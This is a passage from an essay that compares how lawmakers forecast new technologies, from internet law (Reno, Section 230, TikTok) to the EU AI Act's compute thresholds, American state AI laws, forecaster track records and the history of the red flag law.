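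*Paxton* partially corrected *Reno* after 28 years. The Court did not overrule the earlier case, and a general ban on indecency like the one of 1996 would presumably still fail. The 1996 ban itself had a very short correction time, since a judge blocked part of it within about a week of its signing, before publishers had rebuilt their sites to comply.

### Caution about new technology

In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's tax on an airline's whole fleet, although the planes spent most of their time elsewhere. Later courts quote Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in the case for its warning not to "embarrass the future". He reasoned that a court's first answers to a wholly new problem are bound to be incomplete, so it should not try to answer questions that nobody has yet asked. The Court left open what other states could tax, and in 1954 it let Nebraska tax a share of another airline's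 planes that regularly landed there.

*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) concerned a police officer whose employer had read the text messages on his work pager. Justice Kennedy warned that judges risk error if they say too much about a technology "before its role in society has become clear". The U.S. Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the officer had a right to privacy in the messages, and ruled against him because the search was reasonable. It therefore didn't have to make a rule about text messages. In the TikTok case of 2025, the Court likewise assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to the law against TikTok, and upheld the law.

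Justice Antonin Scalia objected in *Quon* that changing times were "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty". Lower courts, employers and police forces need to know what the law is, and a ruling that avoids the question leaves them uncertain. Caution in an opinion can also be superficial. In *Packingham*, Kennedy warned that whatever the Court said about the internet might be obsolete tomorrow, but his opinion still made sweeping statements about social media. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but complained of "undisciplined dicta", meaning remarks the case did not require.

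The TikTok case was a severe test of this caution. The justices ruled two weeks after the last written arguments, on a law that affected 170 million American users. They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their ruling and said that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate inquiry. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposed the law, replied that a cautious court would have suspended the law or sent the case back for more evidence. This is a fair criticism of the word "narrow", because a ruling can decide few legal questions and still affect a great many people. But suspending the law would also have required a forecast that China would do little harm with the data in the meantime.

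The Court had little influence on what happened next. The American Constitution Society's *TikTok v. Garland and Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) reports that the ban took effect on 19 January and TikTok was back within hours. President Trump then paused enforcement for 75 days. Some users had meanwhile joined RedNote, a Chinese app that the Internet Governance Project considered more exposed to the Chinese government than TikTok.

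Five months later, in *Paxton*, the justices cited the TikTok ruling twice, once to support Frankfurter's advice and once for the principle that a legislature need not deal with every part of a problem at once. Feldman (2025), a law professor writing for Bloomberg, reads the two decisions together as the start of an era in which the Court more readily lets governments restrict speech online. The citations are weak evidence for that, because the principle about partial solutions came from a 2015 case. The Court's use of the same, more lenient test to uphold both laws is stronger evidence.

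In *Reno*, by contrast, Stevens wrote about the internet as a whole, and for 28 years lawyers treated his opinion as a general rule. In 2025 the Supreme Court said that *Reno* had decided only "the specific circumstances of the cases" before the Court. These few examples suggest that later judges largely determine how narrow a ruling is, whatever its wording. Leaving a question open helps only if someone returns to it, as the Court did with the taxes on aircraft.

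### Scores for importance and risk

| Decision | Importance | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| FCC inquiries, 1966 to 1980 | Expected computer services to grow, correctly | Right to worry most about the telephone monopoly |
| Indecency ban, 1996 | Did not depend on a forecast of growth | Wrong that most publishers could check ages; the size of the harm to children is still disputed |
| Section 230, 1996 | Expected growth under light regulation, correctly | Too confident that services would police themselves |
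| White House framework, 1997 | About right for 2000 | Too confident that industry would protect privacy |
| *Reno*, 1997 | About right for 1999 | Roughly right about accidental exposure in 1996, but soon out of date; too hopeful about filters |

Officials forecast the internet's importance well because it was already growing fast and they could extend the trend. Their case for restraint became stronger as the internet grew, so they did not need to know that billions of people would eventually be online. Their forecasts of risk depended on how people used the internet, which changed within a few years.

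### Section 230: foresight or a missed chance?

The case for foresight starts with the growth in online posting. In 1996 people posted about 100,000 newsgroup messages a day. In 2023 TikTok's American users uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos, or about 15 million a day. No company could check that many videos for libel before publishing them.

If a service is liable for a post only after a complaint, it has a reason to remove the post even when the complaint is probably false. Suppose a post earns the service one cent, and a complaint about it carries a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $50,000. Keeping the post up would then cost $500 on average. A federal appeals court relied on similar reasoning in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous user had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and given the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to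 do with them. Zeran received many abusive calls and said that America Online was slow to act on his complaints. The court held that Section 230 protected the company even after he had told it about the posts.

Critics regard that reading as the missed chance. Congress wanted to encourage services to moderate, but after *Zeran* a service that ignored complaints had the same protection as one that acted on them. In 2017, Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed that only services taking reasonable steps against unlawful uses should keep the protection. Their test would apply to a company's general practices, which avoids the problem of the single $500 post. It would also lead to lawsuits over what counts as reasonable, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones.

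Congress left copyright out of Section 230, which makes it a useful comparison. Since 1998 a service has generally been safe from copyright claims over its users' posts only if it removes material after a valid complaint. YouTube and other video services grew very large under that rule, so the internet could evidently have survived with less than full protection. But the rule also led to the over-removal that the *Zeran* court feared. In a 2016 study of takedown requests, Jennifer Urban and colleagues found that about three in ten were of questionable validity. Copyright holders are also easier to identify than victims of harassment, and infringement is often easier to recognise than libel, so the same rule might have worked less well for libel or harassment.

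Congress had early warning of some harms but not others. Nobody in 1996 could point to feeds that choose videos for teenagers, and the evidence about their effects on mental health is still in dispute. But the harassment of Zeran began in April 1995, before Congress passed Section 230, and by the end of 1997 his case had shown how far courts would extend the law's protection. Congress could have amended the law then, when few companies depended on it.

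Congress waited until 2018, 22 years after it passed Section 230, to narrow the law's protection, and then only for some claims about sex trafficking. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once, according to the Government Accountability Office, partly because they already had other laws they could use. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case against Google about whether Section 230 covers a service's own recommendations. At the hearing Justice Kagan said that the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". The Court avoided the question by deciding the case on other grounds, which left in place the broad reading of Section 230 that lower courts had adopted in 1997.

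Congress showed good foresight about moderation when it passed Section 230, because the Prodigy ruling would otherwise have exposed services to liability for users' posts because they moderated them. The law's weaknesses were that it also protected services that ignored complaints and set no date for reviewing whether the protection was too broad.

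## The first AI laws as forecasts: 2021 to 2026

Unlike Congress with Section 230, the European Union planned from the start to review its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. But the technology changed before lawmakers had agreed on a text. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021 and intended to evaluate the law five years after it began to apply. The proposal had no chapter on the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later.

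### Rules for listed uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Companies selling systems for these uses would have to check their training data, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system met the rules before sale. Companies would have no new duties for most other AI, though they would have to make clear to chatbot users that they were talking to a machine.

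A system's risk class depended on its intended purpose, as in European product-safety law. This works for a program built to rank job applicants, but it works badly for a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, which can rank applicants, write software and give medical advice. An employer or a small software company that adapted the model for hiring might have to document training data it had never seen. A list of intended uses also could not cover misuse such as planning a cyberattack, because developers do not market models for that purpose.

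The Commission recognised AI's importance and expected benefits "across the entire spectrum of industries", but it seems to have expected them to come from many separate products, each built for a particular job. It called its basic choices "future-proof" and gave itself the power to add uses to the high-risk list, but only in areas the list already covered. It thought careful companies would find the rules easy to follow because the requirements were "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators", and it budgeted for ten officials at EU level.

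There was public evidence for a different future, but it was recent. The Commission's consultation closed on 14 June 2020, three days after OpenAI began offering outsiders access to GPT-3, a language model that could translate, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task. In August 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published an essay predicting events up to 2026, in which such models played a central role. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* reviews how accurate his predictions were.

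Most officials elsewhere shared the Commission's view. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British policy, quotes a House of Lords committee that in 2018 expected AI's real risks to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. As late as July 2022, the British government wanted to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". The Commission's error was therefore common at the time, though GPT-3 had given it a reason to ask the question.

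The European Commission had less excuse for underestimating sexual deepfakes. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were non-consensual pornography. The Commission's 2021 proposal only required people to label deepfakes. In 2026 EU lawmakers banned AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or images of child sexual abuse, and the Commission's *AI Act* page gives December 2026 as the start of the ban. The Commission missed the 2019 warning, and the correction took about five years.

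### How general-purpose models entered the text

The law needed approval from both the European Parliament and the Council, where the EU's member states meet. Their treatment of general-purpose AI changed over successive texts.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No chapter |
| November 2021 | First Council compromise | Exempt in itself |
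| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | First specific requirements |
| December 2022 | Council position | High-risk rules to apply later, in adapted form |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Direct duties for makers of "foundation models" |
| November 2023 | Negotiating draft | Separate chapter, with a threshold of 10^26 operations |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Separate chapter, with a threshold of 10^25 operations |

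The first change made the gap explicit. In the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the Slovenian presidency added an article stating that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose, so selling or using one would not in itself trigger any of the law's requirements.

France held the presidency next and reversed course. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that governments discussed its draft on 17 May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. In December, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council agreed that the Commission should carry out a detailed impact assessment and then decide, in a later act, how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating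 AI* (2022). Lawmakers had begun to correct the proposal before the public took much notice of language models, but ChatGPT probably explains why they stopped leaving the details for later.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating paper of 28 November, contains a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every maker of such a model would have to document it, give information to companies building on it and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

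The correction took two years and eight months from the proposal to the political agreement. That was faster than in most of the historical cases, largely because the law was still a draft and no company had built its business around the original version.

### What the threshold assumed

Lawmakers chose to identify models that posed systemic risk by the amount of computation used to train them, and the EU AI Act set the threshold at 10^25 operations. The amount for a given model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is about thirty times higher.

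A model above the compute threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can try to rebut that presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the threshold the most concrete of the Act's several ways to identify these models. It defends such thresholds as a first filter because companies can estimate compute before training starts.

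With a threshold of 10^25, the chapter covered the best models already on sale, whereas 10^26 would have covered only future models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Lawmakers were assuming that the models already on sale might be dangerous enough to need supervision, and that few companies would have to bear the cost.

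The second assumption held for about a year. In July 2024, only one model available in the EU was officially reported to be above the 10^25 threshold, though outside estimates added several more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26 by April 2025, and forecast 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A constant growth rate between the April 2025 count and that median implies about 65 in December 2026, and about 11 above 10^26. These figures are rough because many companies no longer disclose their training compute.

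The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which needs no new law and takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to spare local companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission published six outside studies on how to classify models that October, and an internal note listed a threshold review among its priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 it had still not committed to a change, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold and its enforcement powers would begin in August (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The NIH moved faster, changing its recombinant DNA rules several times in a similar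 period after its first revision.

Raising the threshold tenfold would not keep the number of covered models low for long. The 2025 study's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, nearly three times as many as had passed 10^25 when the study appeared.

### Does training compute still track capability?

Among companies using similar methods, more training compute still tends to produce a more capable model. But methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At that pace, it would halve four and a half times in the three years after December 2023. A model as capable as one that had needed 10^25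 operations would then need about 4 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Across the full range of their estimate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 6 and roughly 150.

DeepSeek's V3 model shows that a newer model can outperform an older one with much less training computation. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. Companies have also learned to improve answers by letting a model compute for longer while it responds, which adds nothing to its training total.

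The threshold has therefore become either too low or too high, depending on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and by that definition the threshold is too low, because it now catches models well behind the leaders. If the purpose is to guard against a fixed danger, such as the ability to help an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold is too high, because smaller models can reach the same ability. France and Germany's proposal would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Lawmakers could leave this conflict unresolved in 2023 because the most advanced models were also the ones that worried them.

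*Data-Centric AI Governance* goes too far in calling compute thresholds futile. The companies with the most computing power can use the new methods too, so a threshold still finds the developers likely to reach a dangerous ability first, though it is a poor way to find those who reach it a year or two later.

### The amendment of 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and began to apply in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The main duties for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices a year later.

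In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. The delay became law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties for AI inside products now start on 2 August 2028, one year later than planned.

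The EU's AI Act states its requirements in general terms, such as "accuracy" and "robustness", and leaves standards bodies to work out what a company must measure. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver those standards in April 2025, but the Commission had still not adopted them in 2026, according to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026). Many countries were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities. The Council of the European Union concludes in the preamble to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that these delays made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

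The selective delays support this explanation, because lawmakers postponed the duties that depend most on the missing standards but kept the existing bans and added a new one. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

Industry had also been pressing for relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay. Lawmakers also made changes that late standards cannot explain. They softened the duty to train staff in using AI, simplified the registration of some systems, gave mid-sized companies concessions previously meant for small ones, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. These changes address complaints about cost. Some of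 those complaints may have been justified, so the pressure from industry does not show that lawmakers were wrong to make the changes.

A third explanation is that the Act's design made a delay likely. Lawmakers fixed the starting dates before anyone had written the standards, and asked engineers to turn fundamental rights into technical tests, even though no measurement can settle, for example, how much bias in a hiring program is acceptable. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that such uncertainty is partly useful because companies and regulators learn what the rules should mean by applying them, and that fixing the details too early would stop this learning. If they are right, lawmakers could never realistically have expected a complete set of standards before enforcement began.

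The three explanations are compatible. Late standards best explain the new dates, and lobbying best explains many of the other changes. The design explains why one missed deadline put the whole timetable at risk. The Commission had proposed starting the duties a set time after standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates, so the same problem could return if the standards are late again.

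### The American order and the state laws

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Biden's officials assumed that danger would come from models larger than any then on sale and that the government needed early notice of them. This was a modest forecast, since reporting takes a company little effort.

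President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three months later, only two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the reporting rule had hardly been tested. The reversal followed an election rather than new evidence about the models.

California's legislature tried a stricter law, SB 1047, which covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and face lawsuits if their negligence led to a catastrophe. The two tests overlapped at first. In training, Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $140 million to $210 million. But once the price fell below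 about $1.45 an hour, a model could pass 10^26 operations and still escape the law. The cost test was meant to protect small companies, on the assumption that a model cheap enough for them to train would not be among the most dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom challenged that assumption when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence. Three months later, DeepSeek's model partly supported his argument by showing how much a developer could do with less compute, but it did not show that small models were dangerous.

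Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his doubts about the threshold were evidently not decisive. SB 53 differs mainly in its requirements, and it drops SB 1047's liability provisions. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all developers it covers must report critical safety incidents, usually within fifteen days. A less burdensome precaution makes sense at a lower probability of disaster, so a legislator could support SB 53 while thinking catastrophe quite unlikely. The law took effect in January 2026, and starting in 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

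New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, though companies must report incidents within 72 hours. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

Republicans in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase a state law. The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026.

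A bipartisan bill drafted in June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporters of an override must believe that the lack of state rules will do little harm before Congress acts, or that conflicting state laws would do more. That belief is much easier to defend for three years than for ten. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

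### How well forecasters did

Forecasters outside government have had mixed success, even over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts from a survey with the results a year later. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60 per cent and models reached 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, the ability with the most direct bearing on security. The median forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

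The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48 per cent hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how bold the predictions were, and it does not show whether the missed predictions were too high or too low.

Lawmakers have a harder task because they must look further ahead. If a rule takes three years to draft and two more to apply, they must forecast five years ahead. Benchmarks also measure only ability, so lawmakers could not have predicted how much harm AI would do even from perfect forecasts of test scores.

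### What can be scored in December 2026

Some of the lawmakers' assumptions have already met a clear test.

| Assumption | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk depends on a system's intended use (EU, 2021) | Models with no single purpose became central | Wrong for those models; corrected in 32 months |
| Careful companies already meet most requirements (EU, 2021) | Lawmakers found the burden "heavier than expected" | Too hopeful |
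| 10^25 operations picks out the most advanced models (EU, 2023) | A handful in mid-2024, about 30 by April 2025 | Right for about a year |
| Standards will be ready before the high-risk duties start (EU, 2024) | They were not | Wrong |
| Models above 10^26 operations are still to come (US, 2023) | Two by April 2025 | Right, but Trump had revoked the order |

European lawmakers expected AI to change more slowly than it did and their own institutions to work faster than they did. Either error would have caused trouble by itself, and because lawmakers made both, the rules arrived late and the technology had already changed by then.

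Most of the forecasts of risk cannot be judged yet. Companies do not have to comply with the high-risk duties until December 2027, so it is too early to know whether those duties will prevent much discrimination in hiring or lending. Newsom's veto cannot be judged either, because nobody knows what developers would have done under SB 1047.

The question of catastrophic risk will take the longest to settle. Suppose 65 large models were each in use for a year and none caused a catastrophe. By the rule used earlier for leaded petrol, the true rate could still be as high as 3/65, or about 5 per cent per model per year. The models also keep changing, so a safe year with one generation is weak evidence about the next.

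Comparing places will be less useful for AI than it was for electricity or film. A town without a power station had no electric light even if the next town had one, and Ohio's censors controlled only what people in Ohio saw. But AI companies sell largely the same models in Europe, California and Texas. If a company makes a model safer to satisfy one government, people under other governments get much of the benefit, so it becomes hard to see how the effects of strict and lenient laws differ.

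## How the cases compare and what larger samples show

The table scores all eight cases in the same way. An entry of "right" means right in direction and rough size.

| Case | Importance assumed | Risk assumed | Outcome | Error | Correction time and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric lighting, Britain, 1882 | A second gas, supplied town by town | Private monopolies would overcharge | Motors and trams spread, and networks outgrew towns | Importance too low; risk unclear | 6 years for the companies' tenure, after investment failed and the industry lobbied; 44 years for local supply |
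| Film, US, 1915 | Popular amusement, not part of the press | Films could corrupt their audience | Film carried news and propaganda; studies of harm were ambiguous | Missed its role in public debate; risk unclear | 37 years; new free-speech law and an independent distributor's lawsuit |
| Leaded petrol, US, 1926 | Wide use possible | Safe as used so far | Nearly universal use and widespread harm | Importance right; risk too low | Nearly 48 years; health evidence, a looser standard of proof and catalytic converters |
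| Nuclear power, US, 1954–1974 | At least 850 gigawatts by 2000 | Severe accidents extremely rare | 98 gigawatts; one partial meltdown that exposed the public to little radiation | Importance far too high; meltdowns probably likelier than assumed | 20 years to separate promotion from regulation, after criticism of the conflict of interest |
| Mobile telephones, US, 1947 | A luxury for a few | Little lost by waiting | 109 million American subscribers in 2000 | Importance far too low; no forecast of physical harm | 35 years; empty television channels and new technology |
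| Recombinant DNA, US, 1976 | Useful medicines likely | Altered bacteria might cause an outbreak | Human insulin and no known outbreak | Importance right; risk too high for ordinary work | 2.5 years; required reviews and safety research |
| Internet, US, 1996–1997 | Fast growth | Publishers could check ages; services would police themselves | Fast growth, with new harms | Importance right; risk mixed | 16 months for the indecency ban, in court; 22 years for a narrow change to Section 230 |
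| AI laws, EU, 2021 | Many separate products | Danger depends on intended use | General-purpose models became central | Missed the main kind of product; most risks still open | 32 months; new models appeared while the law was a draft |

### Quick and slow corrections

The cases of recombinant DNA and leaded petrol differ partly because only NIH had to keep reviewing its decision. But a review date is neither necessary nor sufficient for revising a decision. Parliament amended the Electric Lighting Act after six years without one. Congress meant the liability cap for nuclear accidents to last ten years but has repeatedly renewed it.

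The burden of proof also mattered, but it speeds up the correction of a mistaken forecast only if the side that carries it can get the evidence. For recombinant DNA, biologists carried the burden and could do the safety research themselves. For leaded petrol, the critics carried it, while the companies paid for most of the research. AT&T had to demonstrate demand for mobile telephones while the FCC withheld the channels on which customers could have tried them.

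Electric lighting offers the best comparison, because Parliament soon lengthened the companies' tenure but kept supply local for decades. The failure of the short tenure was easy to see, since nearly all the companies' early orders lapsed, but nobody could count the regional networks that engineers might have built without council boundaries. Councils also had more to lose from regional supply. In 1888 they lost the right to buy out companies early but gained something close to a veto over new ones, whereas regional supply would only have taken power away from them.

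Leaded petrol allows a similar comparison. After the highly visible factory deaths of 1924, sales stopped within seven months, but officials took nearly half a century to act on the slow poisoning of the public, which was much harder to see. In the other slow cases, too, those comfortable with the existing rule had more influence than the people it hurt. Broadcasters held the frequencies that mobile telephones needed, and the big film studios found censorship tolerable.

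These conditions tend to occur together, so eight cases cannot show which matters most. With leaded petrol, all of them hindered correction, while with recombinant DNA nearly all of them helped.

Corrections may also come faster when they loosen a rule than when they tighten it. The quickest corrections to rules already in force relaxed or removed restrictions on recombinant DNA, electric lighting and online indecency. Tightening usually took about two decades or more, as with leaded petrol and Section 230. The main exception is the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, which lawmakers added to the AI Act two years after it entered into force. Lenient rules become entrenched, as Collingridge would have expected, but restrictions can too, as happened with film and mobile telephones.

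### Importance or risk?

Officials got importance roughly right in three of the eight cases. Their forecasts of risk are much harder to score. Later evidence made the risk fairly clear only for leaded petrol, which officials underestimated, and for ordinary experiments with recombinant DNA, which they overestimated. Researchers never settled how much harm films did, and most of the dangers that AI laws address have not had time to appear. The cases therefore cannot show whether officials are better at forecasting importance or risk.

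The cases suggest that a technology's importance is easier to predict when demand for it is already visible. Leaded petrol could go into cars that people already owned, doctors already needed insulin and growth hormone, and the number of internet users had been climbing for years. Most of the bad forecasts involved uses that had barely begun, such as electric motors in factories or a single AI model that does thousands of different jobs. Nuclear power is an exception, because everyone understood the demand for electricity and the AEC still overestimated the number of reactors about ninefold.

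AT&T's forecast for mobile telephones was too low by a factor of about 120. Someone who concluded from this that experts underestimate growth would have raised the AEC's forecast, which was already too high.

### Why famous cases mislead

The eight cases cannot show how often officials misjudge a technology, because wrong decisions are more likely to become famous. In 1876 William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) observes that this earned him "an odd immortality". Executives who sensibly refused to buy useless patents that year did not become famous for it.

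A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose officials make 1,000 early judgments and get 100 of them badly wrong. Historians write about half of the bad ones and 2 per cent of the rest. Readers hear of 50 failures and 18 successes, so nearly three-quarters of the famous judgments are failures, although the true rate is one in ten. Selection probably also makes mistakes seem to take longer to correct than they do, since a mistake that lasts for decades affects more people and leaves more for historians to study.

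Writers can pick cases to suit either side. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) uses the printing press, magazines and lifts to argue that new machines provoke fear and then hasty laws. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of the cases in its two *Late lessons* volumes are missed warnings. One of them, leaded petrol, has a chapter in the 2013 volume and is also among the eight cases here, so the two collections are not fully independent evidence.

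Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* shows how such a collection can mislead. It opens with a vicar who feared the printing press and an Ohio school board that called the steam railway a device of Satan. It then argues that worry about human-like AI is overwrought, because research "is not progressing with the feared apocalyptic pace". That reassurance looks much less convincing now. The stories about printing and railways did not support it, because it is easy to collect examples of fears that came to nothing.

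### The red flag law

People arguing about technology regulation often cite Britain's red flag law, and the story has changed in the retelling. Howell writes in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* that regulations in both Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of the motor car in the late nineteenth century.

The British law behind the story, the Locomotive Act of 1865, was written before petrol cars existed and dealt with steam-driven road engines, some of which weighed 12 to 14 tons. It required each engine to have a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses to pass. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had heard of fatal accidents, and the engines did frighten horses. A walking guard was a reasonable precaution on a road full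 of horses, although a few members already thought two miles an hour too slow.

In 1878 Parliament dropped the red flag from national law and reduced the distance between the vehicle and the person walking ahead of it to 20 yards. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, so no national law in Britain ever required a red flag in front of a petrol car. But someone still had to walk ahead, and the old speed limits still applied, because the 1865 Act covered any road locomotive not powered by animals. In 1896 Parliament freed light vehicles from these rules and allowed them to travel at up to 14 miles an hour. Many accounts merge the two changes and say that Parliament abolished the flag in 1896.

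The 1865 Act is therefore poor evidence of how lawmakers forecast the car. The ten years after Benz's patent are more informative, because in that period a rule written for heavy engines held back light cars. The rule applied to them because its definition was broad, and nobody was required to review it. Parliament's mistake was to leave the rule in place after light cars arrived, and correcting it took about ten years, rather than the thirty-one counted from 1865.

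The law may have contributed to Britain's late start in making cars, as critics also argue, but it cannot have delayed petrol cars for three decades, because they did not exist for the first two. The United States had no comparable national law and was also behind France, the world's leading car maker until after 1900, so the British law is at most part of the explanation. It may have done more damage to light steam carriages in the 1860s and 1870s, but nobody knows how many people would have bought one.

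### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tried to find out whether regulators often restrict things that turn out to be harmless. For the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, the editors had asked industry for examples but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner instead used a list of 88 cases that somebody had called regulatory false alarms. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had compiled the list from published claims and interviews with experts in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Most of the cases came from four authors or pairs of authors.

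To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. Regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, and later science must have given "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the risk was absent. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile telephones and brain cancer |
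| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force, and the 1976 swine flu vaccinations. Only saccharin and irradiation involved doubts about the safety of a product or process. The other two involved forecasts about a plant disease and a virus.

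The swine flu case began when twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because a rare nerve disease seemed to be more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but some of his colleagues thought too many people would fall ill before the doses reached them. His plan would have been easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended, but more people would have died if the virus had spread quickly.

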